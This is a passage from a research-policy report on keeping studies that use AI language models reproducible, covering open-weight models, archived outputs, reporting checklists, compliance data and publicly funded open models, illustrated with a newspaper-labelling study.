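7. The Provider may review a manuscript for up to 30 days and request the removal of personal data, unfixed security flaws or confidential information that it supplied. The Reviewer will decide disputes. The Provider may not otherwise delay or prevent publication.
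8. If the law bars some Checkers, the Provider will continue to serve the others where it lawfully can, and will extend these periods by the length of any interruption.

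## Open-weight models, saved outputs and better reporting as substitutes

A funder that can't get a company to provide lasting access to its models can still tell grantees to use open-weight models, publish every model output, or record exactly how they obtained the outputs.

### The case for open weights

In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes a rule that Anna Rogers proposed in 2023 for research on language technology. Under the rule, a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible can't be "a requisite baseline", where a baseline is the existing result that a new method has to beat. Authors could still test GPT-4, but reviewers couldn't mark them down for leaving it out. According to Michaelov and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for language-technology papers, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed baselines.

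In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) put the burden on authors to justify using proprietary models. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urge psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting.

Michaelov and colleagues give the most detailed argument. They note that any general claim about a model assumes that the same name will refer to the same system tomorrow. A provider could make this assumption safe by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and committing to both. They knew of no provider that did so. Anthropic now guarantees fixed weights behind each model ID, so part of the complaint is out of date, but it can still retire a model with 60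 days' notice, so access may not last.

Even a fixed version of a commercial model leaves researchers unsure what they are testing, because the product may use tools they can't see. A language model that can call a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone. If a closed product beats an open-weight model at arithmetic, the reason could be better training or a hidden calculator. Researchers who run the open-weight model themselves know whether it has a calculator.

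Some questions also need numbers that closed models don't return. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher might give it a story about a camper who forgot a pillow and filled an old sweater instead. Filling it with leaves would be unusual but possible, while filling it with water would be impossible. An open-weight model provides the probability of both "leaves" and "water", even if it would never have chosen either word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that gives probabilities for words the user selects. A researcher can ask a closed model to judge two sentences, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that this is a different task, which favours larger and more heavily trained models.

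The table summarises their conclusions, with examples added.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | A chatbot gives one harmful answer | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution others can check | A mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Its accuracy on news articles | Only with a stable version | Yes |
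| Compare models | Which of two labels better | Only with a stable version and known components | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the outputs | Whether a training method causes bias | Only if the missing data are available too | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the inner workings | Which internal parts produce a label | No | Sometimes, because the training data may be necessary |

The newspaper study fits none of these rows because its conclusion is about newspapers. The argument for open weights is strongest for studies of models, including studies of commercial products for which no other model can be substituted.

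### Objections to an open-weight rule

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models in research on how people use deployed systems or what harm those systems do, just as earlier researchers studied gender bias in Google Translate. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) wants strictly open models wherever possible but also leaves a limited role for research through APIs.

As a milder rule, a funder could require studies that use a closed model to use an open-weight one as well, so that part of each study can still be rerun after the closed model is retired. Many researchers would find this easy to follow. According to Dong and colleagues, 88% of the 2026 papers at three leading language-technology conferences used an open-weight model and 65% used a closed one, so at least 53% used both. The rule would be a bigger change in medicine, because open-weight models make up only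 12.2% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted.

Open-weight substitutes may be less accurate, because the strongest models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers generally shouldn't choose a closed model on reported performance alone, because nobody can reliably compare it with others. That argument is too strong for the newspaper study, because the team can hand-label a sample of its own articles and measure how often each model is right.

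How much worse open-weight models perform than closed ones depends on the task. Benoit and colleagues' re-runs with open-weight models produced much the same party positions, but in Cheng and colleagues' customer-service task, the best open-weight model did far worse than the closed one. Dong and colleagues found an open-weight model accurate enough for their audit, but they didn't test a closed model on the same task.

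A less accurate model need not bias the result if the team corrects for its errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe corrections that use a hand-labelled subsample. In the simplest version, people label a random sample from each year, and the team subtracts the model's average error from its estimate. The smaller the sample, the less certain the correction:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × error rate / articles hand-labelled per year)

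Suppose a closed model mislabels 10% of the articles and an open-weight model 14%, each with as many false alarms as misses. With 500 hand-labelled articles per year, the correction adds a 95% margin of 3.9 percentage points to the estimated rise for the closed model and 4.6 for the open-weight one. The team can close that gap by hand-labelling 700 articles per year instead of 500. At three minutes each, the 400 extra articles across the two years take 20 hours. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also report that combining several open-weight models recovers much of the precision lost in the correction.

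**Cost.** Most researchers who use open-weight models choose small ones. The median size in Dong and colleagues' audit is 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a single GPU. The audit itself used a model with 31 billion weights to extract data from 74,029 papers, which took about 90 GPU-hours, including failed jobs. At the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, that is about $270. At the same rate per document, one run through the 10,000 news articles would cost about $36, probably less because articles are shorter than papers. A model that reasoned at length would cost more.

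The largest open-weight models are expensive to run. A model with a trillion weights needs 32 GPUs, which cost $96 an hour, and somebody who knows how to set them up. Dong and colleagues found that countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher were 20% to 33% richer per person, while the use of closed models was less closely tied to wealth. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fact that anyone with a bank card can use an API. A funder that requires open weights should therefore pay for computing too.

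Researchers can rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, but the host can retire it. By mid-July 2026, ten of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were no longer available through the study's hosting service, including versions of Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. This matters much less than losing a closed model, because anyone who has kept the weights can run them elsewhere. Research teams should save a copy of the weights if the licence allows it, because the developer may not keep the download online.

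**Training data.** Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. If that data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. In the newspaper study, the training data might have included the 2014 articles but not the newer ones, and the model might label the two groups differently. Closed models have the same problem. Michaelov and colleagues point to a few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also release the training data and code.

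Downloadable weights also don't help if the paper fails to identify them. Dong and colleagues found that 19% of mentions of open-weight models gave no size. Without it, a team trying to reproduce the study can't tell whether "Llama 3" means the version with 8 billion weights or 70 billion. For their own model, Dong and colleagues recorded the exact file, the number format and the version of the software that ran it.

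### What saved outputs let others check

An archive of prompts and answers preserves a study's evidence after the model is no longer available. A critic can use it to count mistaken labels, recompute the percentages, look for errors in the code or try another statistical test. But the critic can't use it to find out how the model would have labelled a new article, or whether it would give the same labels again.

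The archive is more useful for answering that last question if it includes repeated runs. Saving five answers per article, rather than only their majority label, shows how much the model's answers varied at the time. At 500 tokens per answer, 50,000 answers take up about 100 megabytes of text, so there is little reason to keep only a summary.

Researchers should also report when a model fails to give a usable answer, because how they handle these failures can change the result. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts. In one, the researchers discarded texts that triggered a content filter. In another, they kept asking until the model gave a number.

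Suppose a filter had blocked 50 of the newspaper team's 2014 articles and 250 from 2024, and the published 30% and 36% covered only the rest. If a critic knows how many articles are missing, the extreme cases set limits on the true figures:

| | None of the blocked articles is hostile | All of them are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 2024 | 34.2% | 39.2% |

The rise is then between 3.5 and 9.5 points. The main result still holds, but the size of the rise is much less certain, and nobody could have calculated this range from the published percentages alone.

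Copyright can prevent the team from publishing the articles. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 17 sources, four of which came without permission for others to republish their text. Its archive works around this by giving each source's address and version, a hash of every saved file and a script to fetch the files. The newspaper team could do the same, but this can't recover the original text of an article that a newspaper has since edited. The team may also have to remove any long quotations from the articles in the model's reasoning before publishing it.

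Readers also can't tell from an archive whether it is complete. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that researchers aren't used to reporting every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest mistakes and selective reporting. A team that tried ten prompts and archived only the one with the largest rise would appear entirely open. A funder could reduce this risk by having grantees register their main prompt before they label the full set.

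Such archives are probably rare. In the same audit of research on compressed models, none of the 16 eligible sources had released item-by-item answers for the matching task, though the field is narrow and the sample small. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves, does recommend archiving the raw answers.

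### Reporting rules in three fields

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items with 50 parts for studies in medicine, many of them about patients and clinical use. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter list, GUIDE-LLM. Feuerriegel and colleagues asked 68 experts to rate possible items and then 80 to vote on them, and kept the 14 items that more than two thirds supported. Dong and colleagues propose a third list, for language technology, with four items about the life of a hosted model.

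| What authors report | TRIPOD-LLM | GUIDE-LLM | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of use | For closed models, in evaluation studies | Yes | Yes |
| Access route | Partly | Yes | Yes, with the API version |
| Exact prompts | How the authors designed them | Yes | Yes, or a reason for withholding them |
| Saved answers | Availability of study data in general | Optional transcripts | One way to meet the retirement item |
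| Retirement status | No | No | Yes |
| Plan for after retirement | No | No | Yes |
| Cost or computing used | For most study types | Optional | Yes |
| Free access from a company | Under funding and conflicts of interest | Yes, by name | No |

The experts behind GUIDE-LLM did not reach agreement on requiring researchers to justify their choice of model, so that item is optional. Spirling and McLoughlin, who had called for justification and for open models, both co-wrote the checklist. The vote suggests that many specialists will accept more disclosure but not a rule about which models to use, although some panel members also co-wrote the checklist and the panel may not represent the field.

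Dong and colleagues' four lifecycle items cover the access platform, the model's retirement status, a plan for after retirement, and usage and cost. They compared their list with GUIDE-LLM and three conference checklists and found no equivalent of the retirement items. The newspaper team's entry on retirement status would have changed between submission and revision, so journals should ask for this entry again just before publication.

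The plan is the most useful of the four items, but authors can meet it by publishing the model's answers, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting how it performed, or merely by stating that exact repetition will be impossible. A funder that wants more than a warning should accept that statement only when the team can show that neither of the other options is feasible.

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat unjustified use of a closed model as a valid reason to reject a paper. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to use their reporting items only to see what authors did, partly because judging institutions by their spending could hurt poorer ones. Each position suits different items. Reviewers can fairly threaten to reject a paper that omits the model version, because authors can easily supply it, but a small budget is not a flaw in a study.

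### Whether researchers follow the rules

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers from late 2022 to the end of 2024. All named their model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of use and 41.1% the full prompts.

They also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share of papers that gave an exact model version barely changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while more papers gave examples of their prompts. The later group covers only about five months, and many of its authors had probably finished their work before they could have read the guideline, so the comparison doesn't show that the guideline failed.

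More recent evidence is limited. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none reported complete prompts. Only one cited TRIPOD-LLM, and it too gave only part of its prompts. Of the 27 social-science papers that Desai and colleagues examined, four explained how the authors had turned the model's text into numbers or categories.

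GUIDE-LLM is too new for a count of how many authors use it, but some already do. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes the form. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version, in which the researchers state that they didn't report the models' sizes and that some API names may later point to a different model. This warning is useful to readers, but it doesn't give them access to the original model once the name points to another.

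Funders are well placed to improve compliance because they can withhold the last payment. A grant officer can check in a few minutes whether a paper names a snapshot and whether the archive opens. Checking whether the archive is complete takes longer, so the funder could do this for a random sample of grants by having someone recompute the main result from the archive.

### Public money for open models

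Funders can also pay for models that researchers can keep. In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle leads the work. NSF describes the goal as a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that the project will last five years and that Ai2 will release the training data along with the weights.

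This avoids the bargaining problem in the developer condition. OpenAI would lose a commercial advantage by releasing its weights, whereas Ai2 describes the project in *NSF OMAI* as an extension of its existing open models, Olmo and Molmo. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since scientists who run their own models need chips. Noah A. Smith, who leads the project according to Ai2 (2025), co-wrote the 2024 demand that researchers justify closed models. The connection doesn't weaken the argument for open models, but readers should know about it.

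The project's new computers were running by 2026. Ai2 says others will be able to reuse and extend each training run, which would let researchers study how a model came to behave as it does and not just how the finished version answers.

OMAI's budget is tiny compared with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unlikely to match their best models. It doesn't need to if its models can label newspaper articles about as well as a small commercial model, which each team would have to test on its own texts. For studies that used a closed model, the project can only offer a substitute that nobody will withdraw.

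### The newspaper study under each remedy

| Remedy | Extra work for the team | What a second team can do after 11 December 2026 | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from the start | About $36 of GPU time per run, software setup and perhaps 20 hours of hand-labelling | Re-run the whole study, reword the instruction, add articles | Get exactly the same text on different hardware |
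| Closed model plus an open-weight one | The same GPU time, with less hand-labelling | Re-run the open-weight half and compare it with the saved labels | Re-run the closed half |
| Saved outputs, including refusals | A few hours and about 100 megabytes | Recount, find mistaken labels, redo the statistics | Test a new instruction or new articles on gpt-5-mini |
| Full reporting | An hour or two | See what the team used and choose a suitable substitute | Run the original model |
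| Fully open model, such as one from OMAI | As for any open-weight model | Also check whether the training data contained the articles | Learn anything about gpt-5-mini itself |

The team in the example used a closed model, so it should ideally add to its archive before the shutdown. It could label all 10,000 articles with ten reworded versions of its instructions, which would cost about $40 at GPT-6 Luna's prices, and run an open-weight model on the same articles. Later critics could then see how much the six-point rise depends on the wording or the model, at least for the alternatives the team tried.
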